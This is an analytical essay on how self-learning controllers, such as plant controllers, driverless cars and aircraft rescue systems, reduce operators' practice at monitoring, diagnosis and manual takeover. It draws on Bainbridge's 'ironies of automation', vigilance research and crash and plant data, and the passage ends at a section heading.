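# Self-learning machines and the loss of human problem-solving and takeover skills

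## Self-learning machines and the work left to their operators

A self-learning machine learns its behaviour from data or experience instead of following fixed rules. Such software steers cars, reads medical images and writes computer code, and aircraft designers are trying to bring it into the cockpit. In most of these settings, a person is still responsible for the result. This person, the operator, may be a driver, a clinician, a pilot or the controller of a chemical plant. An operator may have little to do for weeks, but when the machine fails or hands the task back, the operator has to find out what went wrong and may have to do the whole job by hand.

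That ability depends on practice, and operators get little of it when a machine rarely fails. This worry predates machine learning and first arose about automation in general. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, follow Parasuraman and Riley (1997) in defining automation as a machine performing a function that a person used to perform. Learning changes the problem in two ways. The machine can improve without anyone rewriting its rules, so people step in less often, and its behaviour may no longer rest on any rule that the operator could read.

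### Three kinds of machine

Fixed automation follows rules that people wrote. A simple thermostat, for example, switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It responds to the room's temperature, but its rule never changes, so anyone who has read the manual can predict what it will do.

To build a trained and frozen system, engineers collect examples and run a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. They then stop the training, and the numbers stay fixed while the system is in use. At least one aviation safety device has moved from fixed rules to training. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the older collision-avoidance standard relied on an algorithm that designers worked out scenario by scenario, while the newest one uses weighted risk models produced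 by machine learning. Most AI assistants are also trained and frozen, and their developers later replace the model with a new version. Control engineers have long used a similar but more limited method. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) describes automatic procedures that tune a controller at the start and make no further changes.

An adaptive system keeps adjusting itself while it works. Aircraft were an early reason for engineers to want one. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains that an aircraft responds differently to its controls at different speeds and altitudes, so a controller with constant settings may work well in only a small part of that range. The paper uses a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender, in which an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve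 it. Parameters are numbers inside the controller that set, for example, how strongly it reacts.

The adjustment runs in a loop:

1. Measure the outcome.
2. Compare it with the goal. The difference is the error.
3. Estimate which change in the setting would make the error smaller.
4. Make a small change in that direction, then measure again.

An adaptive controller uses the error to change its own rule as well as the room's temperature. A thermostat changes only the temperature, but because it also carries out the first two steps, its ordinary feedback is easy to mistake for learning.

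A chemical reactor can serve as an example. The reaction gives off heat, coolant carries the heat away, and a controller sets the coolant valve. The goal is 180 °C. For each degree above the goal, the controller opens the valve by θ percentage points beyond its usual position, and θ starts at 2. A simple adaptive rule changes θ at each step by

Δθ = −γ × e × (∂e/∂θ)

where e is the error, ∂e/∂θ is the amount by which the error would change if θ rose by one, and γ is a small number that keeps each correction modest. Say the reactor stands at 183 °C, so that e is 3. Raising θ by one would cool it by half a degree, so ∂e/∂θ is −0.5. With γ at 0.1, the change is −0.1 × 3 × (−0.5), or 0.15, and θ goes from 2 to 2.15. From then on the controller reacts slightly more strongly to the same temperature. Modern learning systems may adjust millions of numbers where this one adjusts a single number, but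 the loop is similar.

A machine that adapts in use has to both control a process and learn about it, and *A Historical Perspective* points out that too much emphasis on either can spoil the other. A reactor always kept at 180 °C, for example, yields little data about how it behaves at 190 °C. The FAA adds that a system may also get worse as it adapts, for instance by learning from anomalous or inaccurate information. It calls frozen systems "learned AI" and adaptive ones "learning AI", and it would assess them differently. Engineers can test a frozen system before use and retest it with each update. Nobody can approve every version of a system that keeps changing, so the assessment has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA still regards as a research topic.

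European law makes the same distinctions. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, an explanatory paragraph of the EU's AI Act, excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people from the Act's definition of AI systems, includes systems that learn from data, and uses "self-learning capabilities" only for a system's capacity to change while in use. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but does not have to. The broader sense of "self-learning", which includes frozen systems, suits a discussion of human skill better because a frozen system can also be good enough to leave its operator with little to do.

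### One operator, three controllers

Suppose an operator named Ruth looks after the reactor on the night shift. The plant is imaginary, but learning controllers do run some real ones. Her work has four parts. Monitoring means watching whether the process and its controller behave as they should. Diagnosis means finding the cause when they don't. Manual takeover means assuming direct control and setting the coolant valve herself. Recovery means bringing the reactor back to normal running, or shutting it down safely, and deciding when to return the valve to automatic control.

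Ruth begins with fixed automation, in which a set rule controls the valve. The rule works well enough on an ordinary night but poorly when the raw material changes, so about twice a shift she sees the temperature wander, works out why and corrects the valve by hand. She can diagnose equipment faults fairly directly because she knows the rule and can compare it with what the valve is doing. Any difference points to a fault. If deposits build up in the cooling pipes, the reactor starts to run a little warm, which gives her a visible reason to investigate.

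The company then installs a model that was trained on two years of plant records and then frozen, and the model now sets the valve. It handles the usual variation in raw material, and Ruth now steps in about twice a month. Monitoring now also requires her to judge whether tonight's conditions still resemble those in the records. If a new supplier's material reacts faster than anything in them, the model may set the valve poorly even though no part is broken. She can't check the setting against a written rule. Takeover feels much as it did before. Recovery may now take weeks because engineers have to retrain and test the model, and Ruth may have to run the reactor some other way in the meantime.

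With the adaptive controller, Ruth steps in perhaps twice a year. When deposits build up, the controller compensates by opening the valve further, so the temperature stays near 180 °C and Ruth sees a flat line. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that conventional controllers can mask faults in this way, and adaptation can mask them for longer. Eventually the valve is fully open and the temperature climbs. Ruth takes over a reactor that has no cooling in reserve. To diagnose the fault, she needs the history of the controller's settings as well as the present readings. Recovery has changed too. If the controller adapted to a faulty thermometer's readings for a week, the settings from that week remain after a technician replaces the thermometer, and someone has to decide which earlier settings to restore.

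Ruth still has all four tasks after both changes of controller, but she has far fewer occasions to practise them. At these invented rates, she would intervene 400 times in a year of 200 shifts with the fixed controller, 24 times with the frozen model and twice with the adaptive controller. Some plants could reduce her work further with an automatic shutdown. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, because something or someone has to keep flying it.

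A machine's capability, meaning how good its output is when it works, is easily confused with its reliability, meaning how often it works. How often Ruth has to act depends more on reliability. A controller might hold the temperature more steadily than any person could and still fail once a week, which would give her regular practice but do the plant some harm.

### Manual and cognitive skills

Bainbridge distinguished the manual skills an operator needs to steady a process from the cognitive skills needed to diagnose a fault. Ruth's manual skill is knowing how far to move the valve and how long to wait before moving it again. Because the reactor responds with a delay, an unpractised operator who sees no immediate effect may open the valve further, overcool the reactor, then close the valve too far and set the temperature swinging.

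Ruth's cognitive skills include long-term knowledge of the process, such as what deposits do to cooling, and the ability to work out the cause of a strange set of readings. They also include planning, since she may have to choose between saving the batch and shutting down while a shutdown is still easy. An operator can be good at the cognitive work and bad at the manual work, or the reverse. Ruth might name the fault correctly and then handle the valve badly, or hold the temperature steady for an hour without finding out why it rose.

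Much office and clinical work depends less on manual skill. For a clinician whose diagnostic aid fails, manual takeover means reading the scan unaided. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the older vocabulary of automation to AI agents, systems that typically use a language model to carry out many steps with little human direction. A programmer who approves an agent's steps is doing an operator's job, and nearly all of the work is cognitive. The programmer has to follow the agent's plan, judge each action and be ready to intervene.

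### How an operator can fail

Five terms describe what may go wrong with the person. They overlap in everyday speech, and some research uses them loosely as well.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after a long period of good performance. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by the machine's error, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice revealing complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, instead attributes both acting on bad advice and failing to act without advice to automation bias, and finds that attention is central to both phenomena. The two can be hard to tell apart when an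 alarm fails to sound, because the plant's records could look the same either way. An operator who never looked at the temperature was complacent, while one who saw it rising and dismissed it because no alarm had sounded showed automation bias.

Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening in a process, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator is out of the loop when she no longer knows the current state of the process because a machine has been controlling it. Some researchers also use "out of the loop" to include lost skill, but the narrower meaning is more useful because an operator can lose track of a process and still be able to run it. Designers can choose levels between full manual control and full automation, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels that keep the operator involved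 in the task.

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through disuse. Deskilling is a broader term for a decline in the skill of a person or workforce, which can happen without skill decay if newcomers never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues raise this possibility for people who learn a job when AI agents already do much of it.

These conditions are easier to tell apart during a failure, because each should cause a different kind of trouble. Suppose the adaptive controller runs out of cooling at 3.40 in the morning.

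| Condition | What Ruth does after the failure | What would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation complacency | Notices late, then handles the reactor competently | Checking the readings more often |
| Automation bias | Sees the temperature rise but waits, because the controller's screen reports normal running | Giving the thermometer more weight than the screen |
| Out of the loop, with low situation awareness | Notices at once, then loses minutes working out what the controller has been doing | A summary of the past few hours, or more time |
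| Skill decay | Has the facts and the time, but fumbles a diagnosis or a valve change that she once managed | Recent practice |
| Skill never acquired | Fumbles in the same way, with no earlier record of doing better | Full training, since a refresher has nothing to refresh |

A real emergency can involve several of these at once, so an investigator can't infer much about the cause from slow recovery alone. A simulator test can separate some of them. If Ruth still performs badly after an instructor has pointed out the fault and described the state of the reactor, inattention and not knowing what the process is doing can't fully explain her performance.

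### Four views of the problem

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about where self-learning machines lead. Four views cover most of the disagreement:

- **Operators will become unnecessary.** Machines will learn to deal with abnormal conditions as well as routine ones, so the loss of human takeover skills will cease to matter.
- **Automation makes the remaining work harder.** Machines take over the routine work that kept operators practised and leave them the rare, difficult cases.
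- **Firms have economic reasons to let skills decline.** Training and practice cost money every year, while the failures that would justify the expense are rare and may fall partly on others.
- **Practice and design can keep people capable.** Regular hands-on work, simulator training and machines that keep their operators informed can preserve the ability to step in.

The first question is whether the machine still needs people. If Ruth's controller could handle blocked pipes, bad thermometers and unfamiliar materials, and shut the reactor down safely whenever it could not, her fading skill would be a personal loss but would not endanger the plant. If it does need her, the next question is whether people keep checking a machine that hardly ever fails, since operators can't use their skill on a failure they don't notice.

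Experienced operators have to keep their problem-solving and takeover skills, while newcomers have to acquire them, and the evidence could differ between the two groups. A company that still employs people who once did the work manually may appear safe until they retire. Firms' incentives matter most here, because a skill that training could preserve will still disappear if nobody pays for the training.

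Even an attentive, well-trained operator may not be able to take over in time. Ruth may need ten minutes to work out what is happening in the reactor. If it overheats in four, more practice may shorten her response, but the plant also needs an earlier warning or an automatic way to slow the reaction.

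## The case that operators will become unnecessary

Ruth's employer could stop depending on her and let a machine handle emergencies as well as routine work, instead of training her harder or warning her sooner. People who expect operators to become unnecessary think most industries are heading this way, and that worrying about lost takeover skills makes sense only during the transition.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites two popular versions of the idea that operators will become unnecessary, then argues against it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of a coming "useless class", and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that "whole classes of jobs" may disappear. Both were talking about employment more than emergencies. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, offers a more modest engineering version. It describes a future plant with "learning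 and adaptive capabilities that allow responses with minimal human interaction", and expects the plant's operators to move on to higher-level work.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts from human error. In 2015 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported that it had assigned the "critical reason" to drivers in about 94% of the crashes it sampled. The critical reason is the last event in the chain before a crash, and the agency warned against treating it as the cause. Still, people do crash because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Eric Teoh, a statistician at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, said of driverless taxis in Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that "they also don't get distracted, they also don't get drunk". Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association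 of state road-safety officials, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects these cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes many deaths.

Another argument is that machines can learn from each other's experience. A driver who nearly hits a cyclist may be more careful afterwards, but her neighbour learns nothing from it. A developer can turn one car's near miss into a training example and send the improved software to every car in the fleet. People also get tired, and when they retire, they take their experience with them.

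Keeping a human operator in reserve also has drawbacks. She needs time to understand a situation she wasn't controlling, and she may override the machine when it is right. People who hold this view say that once the machine works without her, losing her skill matters no more than losing the ability to drive a horse and cart.

These steps fit into one comparison. Keeping Ruth as a backup is worthwhile if

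n × r × H > m + c

where n is the number of failures a year that the controller can't handle, r is the chance that she rescues the situation, H is the harm that a rescue avoids, m is the yearly harm from her mistaken interventions and c is the yearly cost of employing and training her. Take some invented figures, with m and c together at $150,000 and H at $500,000. At two failures a year and a 90% success rate, Ruth prevents $900,000 of harm and is well worth her cost. Suppose that learning then cuts the failures to one in twenty years, and that lack of practice cuts her success rate to 50%. Now she prevents $12,500 a year, and the company would do better without her. Her cost might even rise, since motivating a person to check a machine gets more expensive as failures become rarer.

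The answer reverses if the rare failure is an explosion that costs $50 million, because 0.05 × 0.5 × $50 million is $1.25 million a year. Anyone who wants to remove Ruth therefore has to show that such failures have almost disappeared, or that something else, such as an automatic shutdown, can limit the damage. Counting human errors doesn't settle this, because mistakes such as closing the wrong valve appear in accident reports, while few records exist of the problems operators noticed and fixed.

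### A chemical plant and a data centre

The closest real equivalent of Ruth's reactor is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, belonged to the chemical company JSR and produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers could not manage two of its valves because rain or snow could suddenly upset the process, so operators set them by hand.

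From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a controller based on reinforcement learning set those valves for 35 consecutive days. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for the results and comes to favour those that score well. This software learned on a simulator, where a bad action could do no damage. Engineers then compared its choices with past plant data, and operators entered its suggested settings by hand for a while before it controlled the valves directly. Yokogawa, which developed the algorithm with a Japanese university, reports that people only had to monitor the process and that the plant's existing safety interlocks stayed in place.

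The plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of further testing. By then the business had become ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran through summer and winter without problems and used 40% less steam than manual control. It also says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But a later customer account, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after that shutdown, and that Yokogawa had revised it using operating data. The old model might have coped with the modified plant, but the improvement came from engineers. In practice, the controller seems to be trained, then kept unchanged until it is occasionally replaced.

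The operators were nervous at first. During the 35 days, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways that had never occurred to them. They have since grown comfortable with it, and one member of the team says it is 100% reliable.

A record without failures can't establish that figure. If failures occur at random at a steady rate and none occurs in a period T, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 840 hours, that is one failure every 280 hours, or roughly every twelve days. Even after a year without failures, the true rate could be about three a year, which is more often than Ruth has to intervene with her adaptive controller. Routine use since the 840 hours should have narrowed the range. The 40% saving in steam is evidence of capability, not reliability.

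The same algorithm now runs part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated copies control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports early results of 10% to 15% lower use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. It also reports a "significant decrease" in manual intervention, but not how often operators still step in.

Google's data centres also moved from advice to control. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that neural networks trained on sensor records had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Staff decided whether to apply the software's recommendations. In 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that the software now adjusted the equipment itself. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one that should save the most energy within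 safety limits. Savings grew from 12% to around 30% in about nine months, which DeepMind attributed to more data, so this system did keep improving during use. Operators set the limits and could end AI control at any time. A separate local system checked each instruction, and conventional rules could take over if the AI failed. Google had given much of the backup role to older, simpler automation. Conventional rules already worked for cooling, so this was probably easier there than it would be for the two valves in Yokkaichi, where such rules had not worked.

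### Aircraft that rescue the pilot

Two aviation systems go further, since they take control from a person in an emergency. Neither of them learns anything.

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. On a training flight in 2016, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn and the system pulled his jet out of a dive. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding a collision, so it acts only at the last moment. An unconscious pilot can't take over, and a disoriented one may have only a second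 or two to react, regardless of practice.

Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, lands light aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. It picks an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but according to the company that operated the aircraft, they chose to leave the system on because of the cloud, icing and mountains as well as the pressure loss.

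That choice supports the view that operators are becoming unnecessary, because two qualified pilots judged the machine to be the safer option. But both systems are in reserve while a person does the flying, so the pilot gets as much practice as before. Ruth's controller reverses this arrangement and puts the person in reserve. The aviation cases show that a machine can perform some rescues better than a person, but there are limits. Autoland, for example, needs satellite navigation and a suitable runway within range. A plant could similarly use an automatic emergency response and still let Ruth run the reactor by hand on some shifts.

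### Waymo's crash record

Cars supply far more data. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, trains its software on recorded and simulated driving and installs finished versions in its cars, so this is again a trained system that engineers keep replacing. By the end of June 2026, the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports company figures of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, the whole distance would involve about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower.

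*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study published by IIHS in July 2026, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles. It also found that driverless cars had fewer crashes per mile, with 68% fewer overall and 81% fewer involving injuries. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

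*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who found an 80% lower injury-crash rate over the first 7.1 million miles and later extended the comparison to 56.7 million. The reduction has stayed near 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and, as Waymo (2026) points out, the service has expanded into more complex places such as airports. This is good evidence that the cars stay safe as the service expands. It is weaker evidence that they get safer with experience, although harder routes could be hiding some improvement.

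Waymo raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police, according to its Safety Impact page. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how the cars operate around construction sites. Fatal crashes are too rare to compare yet, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

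Critics also object to the comparison with an average driver, who may be distracted or in an old car. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some argue that the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking, and Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that aggregate figures can understate unusual failures. A 2024 study of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly answered the point about old cars. It found about 90% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo's cars than for people driving recent models. A sober and attentive driver in a modern car would be a harder standard, but Waymo says nobody has reliable counts of how far such people drive.

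The claim that the machine does better than the people it replaces is well supported for ordinary city driving. Waymo's passengers don't need any driving skill either, because the car can usually stop. The company still employs remote specialists who guide cars that request help, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why they are still needed. Their skill differs from a driver's, so Waymo has changed the human job but not yet eliminated it.

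### Adding a person to a better machine

Research on joint decisions seems to support removing the person. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, working together improved people's results by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its results by 0.54.

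Most of these experiments predate today's leading language models, and many used simple classifiers. The results also varied so much between experiments that the averages may not predict any particular case. A trial by Goh and colleagues, also from 2024, tested a more recent model, GPT-4. Doctors who could consult it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the same research group's 2025 trial on treatment decisions, GPT-4 did improve doctors' scores, and doctors using it did about as well as the model alone. Adding a person doesn't always worsen a stronger machine's results, but none of these results gives an employer much reason to have someone second-guess every output of a machine that is better at the task.

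Manual takeover is a different task from the one in the experiments, where the AI is working and the person may spoil a good answer. When Ruth takes over, the controller has failed or run out of cooling, and the alternative to her is no control at all. She could save the plant then even if her interventions made the controller perform worse on ordinary nights. A company could accept the experimental results in full, forbid her to touch the valve while the controller is working normally, and still need her to know how to operate it.

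### Skills that people have already given up

The history of lifts also supports the claim that losing a skill nobody needs does no harm. Lift operators once worked a lever and lined the car up with each floor. Automatic lifts replaced them, and few people would want the operators back. The economist James Bessen examined the occupations in the 1950 US census and found that lift operator was the only one whose disappearance he could attribute to automation, which suggests that complete replacement is rare. The loss was safe because a faulty lift can stop. Its brakes hold the car while the passengers call for help, and nobody is in danger if a technician takes an hour to arrive. Passengers need no skill, and technicians still use theirs every week.

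Mental arithmetic is a less clear case, because schools never stopped teaching it. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. The older review, by Hembree and Dessart, covered calculators used alongside ordinary teaching and found one exception: heavy use in the fourth grade, at about age nine, seemed to hold back basic skills. Losing the ability to do long division by hand matters little for most adults, because a broken calculator is easy to replace. A feel for the size of an answer is more important, because a nurse who misplaces a decimal point can get a dose ten times too large from a working calculator and needs that feel to notice the error.

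The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s because satellite navigation seemed to have made it redundant. It resumed teaching it in 2015. An officer in its navigation department explained that the computers had no backup. Jamming or a cyberattack could cut off satellite positions to many ships at once, at a time chosen by an enemy. Spare receivers would help little because they depend on the same signal, and a ship in mid-ocean would still be in danger if it stopped. The Navy could not have revived the skill during an outage. It was able to do so because the method survived in books and almanacs and because it had years of peacetime to bring it back.

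Whether losing a skill was safe depended little on how often people had used it. The loss was safe where a failure left time to fetch help or another device, and where people could recognise a wrong answer without the old skill, but not where one fault could disable both the original system and its backup.

The plant in Yokkaichi passes only part of this test. Its safety equipment can shut the process down, and the team notes that it can return to the current AI model if a new one performs poorly. But the older model may not help if both versions rely on the same faulty sensor. The staff also say that they can stop the AI and go back to normal operation, but for those two valves normal operation meant experienced people setting them by hand. When the plant adopted the controller, Masataka Masutani, who runs production technology there, named the retirement of such people among the industry's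 pressures. If they leave before anyone else has learned to work the valves, the plant's only fallback when a fault affects both models will be a shutdown. That may be perfectly safe for a distillation column, but the plant would lose production.

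## The case that automation makes the remaining human work harder

The people in Yokkaichi who used to set the two valves by hand now watch a controller do it. In 1983 Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make such jobs harder, because the machine takes over the easy parts of the work and people lose the practice those parts gave them.

Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, traces the background of this argument to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Investigators found that operators' errors had helped cause the accident, and some managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove people from such systems altogether. Bainbridge was one of several researchers who explained why this could make matters worse.

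### Earlier doubts in aviation

In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) had already questioned whether automation could eliminate human error. One of their cases was a twin-engined Nord 262 that left Los Angeles in March 1979. To stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine, the aircraft had a device that detects a loss of engine power on take-off and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. A broken hose in the sensing mechanism caused the device to act on the right-hand engine, which had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left-hand engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, where people died.

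Their evidence on lost skill was thinner. They knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on it, but instructors told them that pilots who relied heavily on automation flew noticeably worse by hand. One training manager wrote that good copilots became passive after eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. When they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, his airline had to double part of their training. The copilots were also learning a captain's job at the same time, so lost skill may explain only some of the extra training.

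Wiener and Curry didn't oppose automation. They credited an automatic ground-proximity warning with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, and they listed how quickly skills are lost as a question for research. Bainbridge developed many of the same concerns into an argument about automated processes in general.

### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge began with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and wants to remove him. She noted that designers make mistakes too, and that their mistakes can cause trouble when the plant is running. She gave no figures, explaining that people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them because they were hard to interpret.

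The designer also leaves the operator the tasks he can't work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and he may have given little thought to how anyone will do them. This follows from how designers work and needs little evidence, but the remaining tasks aren't necessarily hard for a person. Ruth, for example, can easily notice an odd smell near a pump, which is difficult for a machine. To show that Ruth's work gets harder, Bainbridge needed to explain what automation does to the operator.

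### Skill, knowledge and the current state

She started with manual skill and cited studies collected by Edwards and Lees (1974), in which operators moved a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators brought the process smoothly to its new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target.

From this she inferred that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. As she describes them, the studies compared experienced people with inexperienced ones and did not follow experts through a period without practice. She stated without a citation that physical skills deteriorate with disuse, especially judging when and how far to move a control. That is plausible, but the studies can't show how much skill an expert loses or how quickly.

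In Bainbridge's account, an expert can set a valve from knowledge of what it will do, while someone out of practice has to make a change and wait for the result. If the temperature then behaves strangely, Ruth can't easily tell whether the reactor is faulty or she moved the valve too far. She has to correct her own mistakes while dealing with the original problem, and her usual actions may not work, because she has probably taken over when something is wrong. Bainbridge wrote that "one can argue" that an operator at this point needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

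Diagnosis depends on knowledge of the process, and Bainbridge thought people could retrieve that knowledge efficiently only if they used it often. She asked readers to think of a school subject they had passed an exam in and never thought about since. She also held that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so people would retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She drew on her own work on operators who learn to control a plant without formal training. They form ideas about how the process might behave and use them to decide what to try. Someone facing an unfamiliar fault has to do the same, but quickly. She added that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

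An operator also needs situation awareness, which in Bainbridge's account includes her own predictions and decisions as well as the readings. Ruth might know that the temperature will peak in ten minutes and that she should leave the valve alone until then. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

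She cited no study for that habit, and the time people take to prepare for an ordinary shift isn't the minimum they need in an emergency. But this part of her argument doesn't depend on skill decay. Even if Ruth had practised on a simulator that morning, she would still need time to find out what the reactor had been doing.

### Watching and checking

The best-known evidence Bainbridge cited came from the Second World War, when British radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he had people watch a pointer like a clock hand for occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour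 session.

Bainbridge described it as "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. That is too strong, since Mackworth's observers detected fewer signals but still detected many. The Research Council chapter describes later experiments, a little more like a control room, in which people watched 6 to 36 sources. Their performance hardly declined over several hours, although they still missed signals. The chapter also reports that much of the usual decline comes from observers growing more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are.

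*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, finds that the causes are still in dispute. Some observers may have looked away or started thinking about something else. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Ruth's position may be worse than these experiments suggest. Three classic studies in the review used about 30 signals an hour, while she has to intervene with her adaptive controller twice a year. People detect a smaller share of signals as signals become rarer, but applying that result to events months apart is a large extrapolation.

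Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring, which leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

A company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask her to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't confirm in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough to make them, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

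This argument rests on logic rather than experiment, and it is stronger for checking a machine's methods than for checking its results. Ruth may be unable to recalculate the best valve setting, but she can read a thermometer. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, provided the result appears while there is still time to act. Ruth can check the controller fairly well if the reactor warms up within minutes, but a doctor whose treatment takes months to show an effect cannot check a machine's advice this way.

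Bainbridge also reported evidence that automation can help in an emergency. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think. A machine that keeps working through an emergency can therefore make the rest of the job easier, so Bainbridge's argument is strongest for the task that the machine has just stopped doing.

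### Why the best systems may need the most training

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice on the job. Wiener and Curry had suggested that intermediate reliability might be the most dangerous. Operators of a very unreliable machine expect failures and become good at handling them, while operators of a very reliable one rarely have to step in. A machine in between can seem dependable and still fail fairly often.

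These two ideas are compatible, as some invented success rates for Ruth show:

| Controller | Failures a year that need Ruth | Success without extra training | Success with extra training | Extra rescues a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 400 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Frozen model | 24 | 90% | 99% | about 2.2 |
| Adaptive | 2 | 50% | 99% | about 1 |
| Nearly perfect | 0.05 | 20% | 99% | about 0.04 |

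As Bainbridge argued, the better the controller, the more skill training has to restore. But with these figures, training prevents the most failures for the frozen model, which is in the middle of the range. Training would be most valuable for the nearly perfect controller only if that controller's rare failures were also far more destructive.

### Accidents since 1983

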